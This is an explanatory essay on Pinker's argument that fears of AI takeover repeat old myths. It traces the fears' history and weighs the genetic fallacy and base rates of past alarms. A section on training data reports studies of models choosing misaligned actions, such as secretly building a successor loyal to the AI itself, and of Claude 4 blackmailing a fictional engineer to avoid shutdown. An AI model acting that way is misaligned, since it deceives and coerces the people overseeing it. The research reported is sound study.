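# Steven Pinker's objection that fears of AI takeover repeat the Golem and Frankenstein myths

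## What Pinker said about myths and AI

The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that the fear of intelligent machines turning on their makers comes from old stories about dangerous creations and forbidden knowledge. On this view, the fear deserves little weight as a forecast about machines because the stories grew out of human anxieties long before computers existed.

Pinker teaches at Harvard and has written popular books on language, the mind and human progress. He has made the point about myths several times over the past decade or so, in different words and about different fears, always alongside other arguments.

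AI takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over human affairs against people's wishes. The value-alignment problem is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want, when a stated goal may leave out things they care about. In one of Pinker's examples, an AI given the goal of maintaining the water level behind a dam might flood a town because nobody mentioned the town. Misaligned goals are one way a takeover might happen. Another is a machine that simply craves power, and Pinker traces the two ideas to different origins.

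### The stories

In the Jewish legend of the Golem, a rabbi shapes a man out of clay and brings it to life as a servant and protector. In later tellings, it runs wild until he turns it back to clay. In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), a young scientist builds a living creature and abandons it in horror. Everyone else shuns it too, and it takes revenge by killing people the scientist loves. In Greek myth, Prometheus steals fire from the gods for the benefit of humans, and Zeus chains him to a rock where an eagle eats his liver every day. The gods make Pandora and send her among humans, where she opens a jar and releases the evils inside. The genie grants three wishes, and the wisher needs the third to undo the first two. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food and family turn to gold too. In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer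 network that has tried to exterminate humanity sends a killer robot back in time to murder the mother of the future resistance leader.

In the Golem story, *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, a human creation attacks people. In the other stories, the trouble comes from fire (Prometheus), from curiosity (Pandora), or from a wisher getting exactly what he asked for (the genie and Midas). So it matters which story Pinker compares to which fear.

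### Pinker's statements, 2014 to 2026

In November 2014 Edge, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's ideas, published *The Myth Of AI* (2014), a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and Pinker was among those who replied. Within days the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, quoted part of his reply in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). Pinker complains there that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". This charge of projection, that people attribute human motives such as the wish to dominate to machines, involves no myth. But Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) reprinted the passage with a different opening, "The other problem with AGI dystopias" (AGI is artificial general intelligence,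 a machine with abilities as broad as a person's). Pinker had evidently raised an earlier problem, and a later book suggests it may have been about myths.

Pinker's next statement came in 2015, when Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) answered that recent small advances had revived "the recurring anxiety that our knowledge will doom us". He called current fears of computers running amok "a waste of emotional energy", and thought the danger was closer to the Y2K bug, the date-handling fault that some people expected to cripple computers on 1 January 2000, than to the Manhattan Project. He names no myth, and his historical claim rests entirely on the word "recurring". Most of the answer gives other reasons not to worry: engineers build in safeguards as they go, AI progresses slowly enough to leave time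 for corrections, and a clever machine need not want power. The closest he comes to naming a source for the fear is near the end, where he sets aside "the sci-fi disaster plots".

Pinker was much more direct in a short video for Big Think, a website that films experts talking about their subjects. The video is undated but appears to be from 2016. He says the argument that superintelligent computers "will inevitably want to take over" "comes from Prometheus and Pandora myths", and adds that it rests on confusing high intelligence with "megalomaniacal goals". He offers no evidence that the argument comes from these myths, though that may be too much to expect of a short video. His choice of myths is odd, because neither story has a creation that wants to rule its makers. The Golem would have been a closer match. The Greek stories share a looser idea with the fear of AI, that some knowledge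 does more harm than good.

In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science adaptation from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker discusses two fears about AI. The first, which he calls the Robopocalypse, is that AI will subjugate humanity, and he says journalists like to illustrate it with stills from the *Terminator* films. He blames this fear on a muddled notion of intelligence, which he traces to two philosophical sources, Nietzsche's will to power and the Great Chain of Being, an old picture of all creatures ranked from lowest to highest. Then, he writes, evil robots began to seem "too kitschy to take seriously", and a new digital apocalypse appeared, "based not on Frankenstein or the Golem but on the Genie", and on King Midas. This second fear is the value-alignment problem. The common summary that Pinker's book dismisses AI risk as a repeat of the Golem and Frankenstein myths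 is therefore not quite accurate.

Pinker contrasts Frankenstein and the Golem with the stories he says the alignment worry comes from, those of the genie and King Midas. The contrast implies that Frankenstein and the Golem lie behind the older story of robots in revolt, so the common summary is right about that story but wrong to apply them to alignment. The summary also leaves out that Pinker doesn't treat the link to the genie and Midas as a refutation. He argues separately that the alignment scenarios are "self-refuting", because they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI yet foolish enough to give it control of everything untested, and an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains yet too dim to grasp what its users meant.

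In 2019 Pinker contributed an essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, to *Possible Minds*, John Brockman's collection of responses to a book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The essay describes a genre of dark warnings about technology in the manner of the Old Testament prophets, including warnings about nanotechnology, genetic engineering and Big Data. Pinker writes that Wiener's warnings hark back to the Romantic revolt against the early factories, and "perhaps" further, to Prometheus, Pandora and Faust, the scholar who sells his soul to the devil for knowledge. For the value-alignment problem he again points to the genie and Midas, and adds "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story in which a charm grants wishes at a terrible price.

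Pinker also writes in the 2019 essay that the prophets' "dark predictions are repeatedly refuted by the course of events", and offers the numbers 1984 and 2001 as reminders. He attributes these failures to the prophets overlooking the laws, norms and institutions with which societies tame their technologies. Pinker tends to conflate the accuracy of earlier forecasts with their origins, which are different kinds of evidence.

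The longest list of doom stories associated with Pinker is also in *Possible Minds*, in the editor's introduction to his essay rather than in the essay itself. The introduction quotes Pinker's remark that catastrophes are easy to invent in "the probability-free zone of our imaginations" and always find an audience. The list follows, outside the quotation marks. It runs from Pandora and Faust through Frankenstein, the population bomb and HAL (the murderous computer in the film *2001*) to the Y2K bug and "grey goo", a swarm of tiny machines that engulfs everything. The remark is not in the essay, and the 2015 answer has only a shorter version of it. The introduction also copies another line word for word from the 2015 answer, so the editor was evidently drawing on Pinker's older pieces for Edge. The 2014 comment, whose first problem is missing, is the most likely source for both the remark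 and the list, but this is a guess.

Pinker still holds the general position. In September, after the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate, Pinker replied with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). Its subtitle grants that "the dangers of AI are real", but in it he stood by his description of most doom scenarios as "preposterous". The first of the letter's four arguments is that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that people wrongly treat intelligence as a single quantity of power. Alexander (2026) quotes this argument in full in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He answered that each generation of GPT models had been more intelligent than the last, and that nobody has a good reason to expect this to stop just short of human level. Pinker returned to the dispute in November with *Will We All Go Together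 When We Go?* (2026), which opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast co-written by Alexander. In one of the forecast's endings, an AI exterminates people because they have become an impediment to it. Pinker has put most of his effort into arguments other than the comparison with myths.

### The objection in steps

Pinker has never set the myth point out as an argument with premises. Assembled from his statements, it goes roughly like this:

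1. The fear of AI takeover descends from myths about dangerous creations and forbidden knowledge.
2. Such myths arise for reasons that have nothing to do with how real machines behave.
3. So the fear deserves little weight.

Pinker says outright in the Big Think video, and more cautiously in 2019, that fears of AI takeover descend from the myths. He mostly leaves the second step of the argument unstated. He comes closest to it when he remarks that doom scenarios are easy to invent and readily find an audience, which explains their popularity without reference to whether doom is likely. In 2015 he expresses the conclusion, that the fears deserve little weight, by calling them wasted emotional energy. But "little weight" is vague, and the objection is much stronger or weaker depending on what the phrase means.

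If Pinker means that the myths show the fear is false, his argument commits the genetic fallacy, because a belief can come from a story and still be true. He does think the takeover scenarios are badly wrong, but he gives other reasons. He also doesn't claim to be certain. Before he turns to AI in the Popular Science adaptation, he writes that nobody can promise that a cataclysm will never happen, and that he isn't promising it either.

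A more charitable reading is that the myths explain the fear. If Pinker's arguments about intelligence and engineering succeed, it is puzzling that so many clever people believe in the danger, and a familiar plot with a strong grip on the imagination would help explain why they do. This reading fits the texts of 2015 and 2018 best. But it means the myths themselves are not an argument against the fear, since the other arguments have to succeed first. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) offers a similar kind of explanation. It asks why so many people keep expecting technology to destroy civilization, and suggests that a common pattern lies behind the many predictions. It also grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately from the trend.

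The remaining possibility is that the fear is weaker evidence than it seems. An outsider who sees many intelligent people worrying about AI may reasonably take their worry as a sign that something is wrong. But if people tend to tell such stories about every powerful new technology, harmless or not, the outsider should give their worry less weight. This modest conclusion is probably the most defensible one, and it doesn't affect any argument that the worried people can spell out. It also fits Pinker's phrase "probability-free zone", which he uses to complain that people mistake a vivid scenario for a likely one.

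### Lanier, Shermer and Andreessen

Other sceptics have invoked the same stories. Lanier, in the 2014 talk that drew Pinker's comment, says that people have wrapped useful techniques such as pattern recognition in a "religious narrative that's a version of the Frankenstein myth", in which engineers are creating a form of life that will surpass and endanger humans. His criticism is broader than Pinker's, because he thinks enthusiasts who welcome the machines' succession share the mythology with those who dread it. He is also less concerned with whether the fear is true than with its effects. He thinks the mythology leads to overpromising and then to collapses in funding, hides the people whose data make the systems work, and draws attention away from physical dangers. He gives the example of cheap assassination drones, which he says would be the problem whether teenagers or an algorithm directed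 them. This argument about drones does not depend on the comparison with Frankenstein.

Michael Shermer, a writer and well-known sceptic, is often on Pinker's side. In a July 2024 article in Skeptic, he repeats Pinker's charge of projection and the claim that the scenarios are self-refuting, but he does not trace the fear of AI to any myth. He tells readers to forget the Hollywood version with its malevolent robots, and describes the serious worry as one about amoral machines that destroy people inadvertently. He does say that the utopian view, in which AI ends poverty and death, sounds too much like religion.

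The fullest version of this objection after Pinker's is in *Why AI Will Save the World*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). He writes that the fear of our own technology rising up to destroy us "is deeply coded into our culture", from Prometheus through *Frankenstein* to the *Terminator* films. Like Pinker, he goes beyond the comparison with myth. He concedes that a moral panic can form around a legitimate concern, and argues separately that AI cannot decide to kill anyone because it is not alive and has no goals.

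Unlike Pinker, Andreessen also presumes that the mythology evolved to make people take the risks of new technologies seriously, since fire, for example, can burn down whole cities. He thinks modern people can do better by reasoning, and he complains that the myths ignore the much larger benefits. But his suggestion conflicts with the second step of the objection. If people kept these stories because new technologies do sometimes hurt those who adopt them, then the stories are connected to real dangers. They would work like an oversensitive smoke alarm, and one would want to know how often its warnings had been false. Andreessen refers readers to the Pessimists Archive, a collection of past panics about technology. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in notes he wrote on a copy of the essay, asked whether anyone had ever *correctly* predicted a bad outcome from a new technology, and if so, where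 those people were in the archive.

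## How far the stories shaped the worry about AI

Pinker's objection starts with the historical claim that the fear of AI takeover descends from old myths, but he offers little evidence for it. Stories could have influenced the people who first argued that machines might take over, or the members of the public who worry about it now. They could also have influenced AI systems, because language models learn from enormous collections of text, some of it about murderous robots.

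### Golems and robots

*Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* (Musa Giuliano, 2020) cites Brian Lancaster, who wrote a book on the Kabbalah and says the early versions of the Golem legend contain neither a servant nor a danger. Making a golem was closer to a spiritual exercise than to engineering. The clay servant who runs wild came later, and Lancaster attributes the change to shifting attitudes towards modern science. If he is right, worries about technology had changed the legend well before it could influence fears of AI.

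The link from the Golem to the robot is firmer. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which Čapek later described as a modern version of the Golem legend. His robots are artificial but biological workers, made in factories, who rise up and kill nearly everyone. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists the play among the early fictional treatments of thinking machines.

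The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov coined the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers. The robots in his own stories obey three laws meant to keep people safe, which he first set out in "Runaround" in 1942. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that after "Runaround" appeared he never stopped thinking about how minds might work. Minsky also grew up with a family tradition that he descended from the rabbi in the Golem legend, though he doubted it influenced him much. Stories about artificial beings were therefore familiar to people who wanted to build AI as well as to people who feared it.

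### Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good

The people who argued that real machines might take over drew on these stories less than one might expect. In 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines". He signed it "Cellarius" and only later embraced its position openly, according to Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*. Butler argued that people were giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves every day, and that in the course of ages "we shall find ourselves the inferior race". In the letter, people lose their supremacy gradually, as more and more of them spend their lives tending machines, and no machine attacks its maker.

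Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and it is hard to tell how serious he was. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads the letter as a satire on Darwin's theory of evolution. Even if the letter is satire, its reasoning comes from Darwin, whose *On the Origin of Species* was then four years old, and doesn't depend on any legend. Butler later reworked the letter into "The Book of the Machines", part of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), so in this case the argument came before the story.

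Alan Turing, who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, was fond of *Erewhon* in his late teens. His mother thought the book had "possibly" set him thinking about building an intelligent machine, and he listed "The Book of the Machines" in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. In a 1951 radio talk, he said that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. From this he concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, in the way Butler describes in *Erewhon*.

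Turing's reasons for expecting machines to become cleverer than people do not come from *Erewhon*. But he does not explain why cleverer machines would take control, and he refers to the novel where an explanation should be. A defender of Pinker could fairly say that Turing uses a story in place of a premise. Pinker attacks that premise directly when he denies that high intelligence brings a wish to rule.

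In another radio talk that year, Turing did not draw on a story. He compared intelligent machines to pigs or rats that might one day surpass us, and thought people would feel "greatly humbled" even if they could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power. He does not sound very frightened, and Gonçalves argues that he was serious about the machines but was also mocking intellectuals who feared for their own position.

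Norbert Wiener used stories far more heavily. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily stop had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. His book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) calls the machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem", but it draws more on stories about magic. Wiener retells "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man asks for £200 and gets it through his son's death, and also uses the tales of the sorcerer's apprentice and of a fisherman and a jinni. He writes that magic in these tales is "singularly literal-minded", and he expects machines that learn to be the same. He warned that a machine playing a war game to win will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless its programmer has defined victory to include survival.

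The monkey's paw illustrates Wiener's war game example, but the example would work without it because it depends only on how a program treats things that its stated goal leaves out. Pinker is right that the alignment worry has been associated with genies from early on, but Wiener didn't need the genie story to reach it.

Elsewhere in the same book, Wiener does use the stories as evidence. He warns against people who want machines as perfectly obedient slaves, and cites "the accumulated common sense of humanity", as found in legends and myths, for the view that sorcery is dangerous to the sorcerer. This is a poor argument, because the legends were never tested against real cases. Allen Newell, who helped to create two of the earliest AI programs, thought that Wiener and others had exaggerated the dangers and the rigidity of machines. But Newell also drew on fairy tales. He called computing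 "the technology of enchantment" and hoped to build an enchanted land with it.

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken German codes alongside Turing, published the other classic argument in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual task. Those machines could then design even better ones. People would never have to invent anything again after the first such machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

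Good admits that novelists had the idea before him. But to reject his argument, a critic has to deny that machines could become that capable, or that each generation could keep improving on the last, and neither claim is about novels. I think stories influenced these four men less than Pinker suggests. They supplied some of the subject matter, much of the vocabulary, and perhaps one step of Turing's argument. They may also have had more influence than the texts show, because a writer can get an idea from a novel and find the reasons afterwards.

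### Fictional evidence

Some of the people most worried about AI have warned against learning about it from films. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called this mistake "generalizing from fictional evidence". On this view, a policy discussion should not start from the *Terminator* films just because they exist. Musa Giuliano explains that films draw attention to a narrow range of outcomes and away from others that may be likelier or worse. Vivid details also make a scenario feel more plausible, although each added detail makes it less probable. This is close to Pinker's complaint about the "probability-free zone".

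Yudkowsky has drawn on fiction in his own work. He traced one of his proposals for giving an AI good values to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, and used two science fiction novellas as examples of results to avoid. Musa Giuliano distinguishes choosing a fictional example for a specific purpose from letting a ready-made one come to mind. That distinction seems right, though he adds that even a careful choice leaves the problem of vividness.

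An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum later replied that AI risk does resemble *The Terminator*, and that people should stop denying it. The comparison has some merit, since a machine also exterminates humanity in one ending of *AI 2027*. But the resemblance doesn't show that one scenario came from the other.

### Public fear

The influence of stories may be easier to find among the public, because most people have seen robot films and few have read I. J. Good. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the results in Good Authority. They asked about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Some questions called the weapons "killer robots". Before giving their opinions, half the respondents had to say which science fiction films and series they had seen. The other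 half did so afterwards.

Neither the label nor the reminder of science fiction had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons did not depend on whether its name included "killer robots". However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger still when they were asked about films first. Young and Carpenter call the effect among fans "strong" but give no figure for it.

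The higher opposition among fans may not come from the films, since people who already distrust machines may enjoy films about them. The order of the questions is better evidence, because the researchers controlled it, but it mattered only for the keenest viewers. The lack of an overall effect doesn't rule out an influence from the films, because Americans have been watching killer robots for decades, and one more reminder might change nothing even if those decades had changed a great deal. The results also concern opposition to a weapon, which is different from fear that AI will take over.

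Comparing countries might show the stories' longer-term influence. Tatsuya Nomura and others developed the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire to measure how people feel about humanlike robots, based on the idea that Westerners and Japanese people feel differently about them. For *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK*, Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn gave it to 100 people in each country in early 2014. The British respondents had more negative feelings about the robots, and nationality accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores (η² = .108). The countries did not differ significantly (η² = .003) on "root anxiety", a scale that includes the statement that developing such robots is blasphemous.

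This is weak support for the influence of myths. The blasphemy question is the closest to the theme of forbidden knowledge, and the British did not stand out on it. The negative feelings were about worries such as lost jobs, laziness and bad influences on children. The questionnaire included a statement that robots will dominate society in future, but the researchers dropped it from the scales because answers to it did not fit neatly with any one group of questions. They also did not ask what respondents had read or watched. In an earlier survey of 335 people, reported in *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues had found the opposite, with the British less negative overall than the Japanese.

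### Stories in the training data

Stories might also make AI more dangerous. A language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the internet, in a stage called pretraining. In post-training, its developers teach it to act as a helpful assistant. If the AIs in the pretraining text mostly lie and grab power, the model may learn that this is how an AI behaves, and do the same when told that it is an AI.

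Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a small language model that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. One version was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with negative text about intelligent non-human characters such as HAL. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

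The researchers then gave each version thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In a scenario based on *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. The table shows how often each version picked the misaligned action before post-training.

| What the model read | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Other scenarios |
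|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

With two options, a model guessing at random would choose the misaligned one half the time, so the 51% does not necessarily reflect a leaning towards bad behaviour. The extra documents about bad AIs also made no difference in scenarios they did not cover, and after post-training, the version trained on them did better than the ordinary one. The fall from 45% to 31% is better evidence that existing text about AI does some harm. The benefit of the good examples is large, and it lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained version with good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary version.

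The researchers tested small models on multiple-choice questions and trained each version only once. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of stories, because the filter removed fiction, news and technical writing on AI safety together. If such text does make models worse, sober warnings about AI may be part of the cause.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has blamed fiction more directly. In an earlier test, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Teaching Claude Why* that the model's safety training had not covered such situations, so it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining. They write that it "most likely" learned this from science fiction. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the scenario gave it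 a name other than Claude, which fits their explanation.

They then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. But this drop does not show that science fiction caused the blackmail. Training on conversations in which Claude advises users about ethical dilemmas also nearly eliminated the bad behaviour, without any stories. None of these experiments tested a model trained without science fiction.

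Public accounts were less careful. Anthropic said on X that the original source of Claude's blackmail attempts was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* reproduced the statement. Leistner's (2026) Euronews article, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, narrowed the source to fictional stories online.

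Even the cautious version is a problem for the second step of Pinker's objection, that the myths have nothing to do with how real machines behave. That may have been true of every machine before language models, but if a model learns some of its behavior from stories, a story about a rebellious AI makes a rebellious AI somewhat more likely, whatever anxieties first inspired the story. The size of this effect in the most capable models is unknown.

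Stories can influence an AI even when they are not about AI. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on 6,000 stories about human characters, and the models' assistant persona took on the characters' traits, especially those of characters who resembled the assistant. A model could pick up a dismissive attitude from a character's body language and then express it in a choice that appeared in none of the stories. If the same holds for fictional machines, HAL may be a worse influence on an AI assistant than the Terminator, because HAL is polite and answers questions, as an assistant does.

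## Whether the origin of a belief counts against it

Even if everyone who fears AI takeover got the idea from the Golem, *Frankenstein* or the *Terminator* films, nothing would follow directly about what machines will do. The real history is messier, but this assumption is the most favorable to Pinker's objection. Leaving aside any stories in their training data, AI systems will behave the same way wherever people's fears of them came from. The origin of the fear might still affect how far anyone should trust it.

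### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy (from "genesis", not "genes") means treating the origin of a belief as if it settled whether the belief is true. The term is usually credited to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, in their 1934 logic textbook, though Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, says only that it probably dates from the 1920s or 1930s. Its early users were thinking of scientific theories, and objected to confusing how someone arrived at a theory with the grounds for accepting it.

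The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said he discovered the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* points out that the dream is evidence neither for nor against the ring, which chemists had to test. Similarly, someone who got the idea of a machine takeover from a film could still be right.

The comparison with Kekulé is imperfect, because experiments have confirmed the ring so thoroughly that the dream no longer matters, whereas nobody can run a comparable experiment on a takeover that hasn't happened. Yudkowsky (2008), who is very worried about AI, concedes in *The Genetic Fallacy* that without such clear-cut evidence, people do need to pay attention to where their ideas came from.

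### When origins matter

Klement gives cases where reasoning from a belief's origin is sound. In one, someone before the 2004 Olympics is sure that the games will be in Athens but doesn't remember why. They reason that they probably read it in a newspaper, that newspapers are usually right about such things, and that the belief is therefore probably true.

It is much harder to use a belief's origin to show that it is false than to show that it is unsupported. A magic eight-ball answers half of all yes-or-no questions correctly, so learning that a belief came from one removes a reason to hold it without giving any reason to deny it. A belief's origin gives a reason to deny it only if the process that produced it yields far more false beliefs than true ones. Klement calls such processes "anti-reliable" and thinks they are rare. One of his few examples is trusting an astrologer who makes very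 detailed predictions about a person's life.

A defender of Pinker might say that doom stories are like the astrologer's predictions, since they are detailed and hardly ever come true. But detailed predictions usually fail whoever makes them, because they can go wrong in so many ways. That justifies giving any detailed scenario a low probability from the start, and its origin in myth is no reason to lower that probability further. The claim that AI systems will gain lasting control is also much less detailed than the plot of *The Terminator*.

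Pinker has also made an objection to how the worry arises that doesn't involve myths. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes him saying that people with this worry start with a couple of assumptions and build "a chain of abstract reasoning", adding one dubious assumption after another. This could be a stronger objection, because long chains of reasoning can lead to false conclusions more often than true ones. If a conclusion needs ten independent assumptions and each is 80% likely, all ten hold only about 11% of the time. But to support the objection, Pinker would have to say what the assumptions are, how likely each one is, and whether the conclusion needs them all, which would mean assessing the argument itself rather than where it came from.

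Klement's paper comes closest to the myth objection when it discusses people who treat the existence of a belief as evidence that it is true. An outsider does this by taking the worry of so many intelligent people as a sign of real danger. A critic can reply that a gripping old plot explains the worry better, and Klement considers such replies legitimate even though they look like the genetic fallacy. Fallacy Files similarly distinguishes testimony, where the source matters, from argument, which people can check for themselves. An open letter from worried experts is mostly testimony, while I. J. Good's claim that clever machines could design cleverer ones is an argument and would be no weaker if he had copied it from a novel.

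Philosophers call the more ambitious version a debunking argument. Its first premise is that a particular cause produced the belief. Its second is that this cause does not track the truth, meaning that it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. The philosopher Guy Kahane, in a 2011 paper analysing such arguments, calls a cause like this "off-track". The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified unless the believer has other grounds for it. In Pinker's case, the premises would be that myths caused the fear of AI takeover and that they would have caused it even if the machines were going to be harmless.

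The second premise is plausible, since people were telling stories about dangerous creations long before anyone could build one. It would be weaker if, as Andreessen suggests, the myths evolved as warnings about real dangers such as fire. The bigger problem is that the argument makes an exception for beliefs that have other grounds. It therefore works well against someone who is afraid only because of *The Terminator*, but hardly at all against someone who has never seen the film and finds Good's reasoning convincing.

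Many people are in between, having met the idea in fiction first and the arguments later. Yudkowsky's advice suits them best. He says that once an idea is in someone's head, they tend to find support for it everywhere, so if its source turns out to be bad, they should doubt everything that grew from it, especially if the source's suggestions all still seem right. His example is people who stop believing that God wrote the Bible but still find it full of indispensable ethical wisdom. He adds that people shouldn't simply believe the opposite, because a bad source is not reliably wrong. A lifelong reader of science fiction who is convinced by an argument for fearing AI takeover should therefore go through it again, more harshly. This is probably the most useful lesson that people who are already worried can take from Pinker's comparison with myths, but it gives nobody a reason to skip the argument.

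### A worked example

Some illustrative numbers make the effect of the myth point clearer. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI takeover is a real danger, or odds of 1 to 9. She then hears that many experts are alarmed. If their alarm is three times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%.

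Pinker then persuades her that old myths would have alarmed the experts whether or not there was any danger. The ratio is now 1, so the odds are 1 to 9 and the probability is back to 10%. It doesn't fall below 10%, because an alarm that would have happened anyway isn't evidence for or against danger. To lower it further, Pinker would have to show that experts are more likely to be alarmed when there is no danger, and the existence of the myths doesn't show that.

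Next she comes across an argument for takeover that doesn't rely on anyone's alarm. She judges that she would be four times as likely to find an argument this good if the danger were real as if it weren't. Her odds become 4 to 9, or about 31%. If the alarm had kept its ratio of 3, her odds would now be 12 to 9, or 57%. So the objection about myths can make a big difference to her final estimate, even though it cancels only the weight of the alarm.

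In real cases, myths may account for only some of the alarm. If experts had an 80% chance of being alarmed with a real danger and a 60% chance without one, the ratio would be 4/3, and hearing the alarm would raise a 10% probability of danger to about 13%. The argument may not be fully independent of the myths either. If a gripping story makes people search harder for reasons to be afraid, they will find more plausible-looking arguments whether or not the danger is real, so a ratio of 4 for the argument would be too high. A reader can correct for this by checking the argument's steps, but someone who can't check them has more reason to discount it.

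### Past false alarms

Pinker and others often combine the myth point with a different argument, that most past alarms about technology were false, so this one probably is too. This argument relies on how similar predictions turned out, not on where they came from, so it isn't a genetic fallacy. It can justify a low starting probability for AI takeover, which the myth point can't.

In a 2018 article in The Globe and Mail, Pinker discusses the Y2K bug. Computer scientists predicted disaster, the world spent about $100 billion on reprogramming, and almost nothing went wrong. Pinker argues that the money wasn't what prevented a disaster, since many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no problems either. That is a good argument, and he needs a similar one for every alarm that people acted on. He also cites failed predictions of mass starvation and exhausted resources.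 But he concedes that Y2K doesn't make every warning a false alarm, and he considers climate change and nuclear war real threats that are far from solved.

The strength of this argument depends on which cases one counts. In the same article, Pinker lists Prometheus, Pandora and Icarus, then Hollywood disaster films, then Y2K, and the list in *Possible Minds* is just as mixed. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Hagy (2023) described in Fortune, blames the myth of Prometheus for people's fears and groups Frankenstein and the Terminator with J. Robert Oppenheimer, a real physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

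A list that mixes legends with forecasts is a poor sample. The people who told the story of Pandora weren't predicting anything, so including her makes the record of failed predictions look longer than it is. The lists also tend to come from people looking for false alarms, who have little reason to record warnings that proved correct.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 health and environmental scares that other writers had listed as examples of needless regulation. About a third turned out to involve real risks. One was acid rain, which an American government programme concluded in 1996 had harmed sensitive mountain forests. For another third, the evidence was still unsettled. Only four met their definition of a regulatory false positive, among them saccharin and the American response to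 swine flu in 1976.

Four out of 88 isn't the share of alarms that were false, so it is weaker evidence against Pinker's side than it seems. Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if a government had regulated the supposed risk. This excluded the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism, which was a false alarm by ordinary standards. A critic writing for Cambridge Network objected to this definition, and the objection is fair for this question. The more useful finding is that about a third of the supposed false alarms were about real risks. This is a good reason to distrust the lists, but it doesn't show how often alarms in general are right. Measuring that would require a sample of alarms chosen without regard to how they turned out.

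*Red-teaming existential risk from AI*, a forum essay, makes a narrower version of the argument: humans have never gone extinct, so the base rate is zero, and any estimate of the threat from technology should start there. The essay acknowledges that the past is a limited guide. Taken literally, though, a starting probability of zero could never rise, whatever the evidence, and no one could be around to observe a record that included human extinction. Other records give very different base rates. Pinker himself notes that at least 99% of the species that ever lived are extinct and that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, though none of these records includes a species that built something cleverer than itself.

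Even if a fair count found that nine in ten comparable alarms were false, this alarm would start with a 10% chance of being true, as in the worked example. The woman in that example had already used the record of past alarms to set her starting point, so she couldn't use it again to discount each new argument she heard. A 10% chance of losing control to machines would also be well worth investigating.

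### "It's science fiction"

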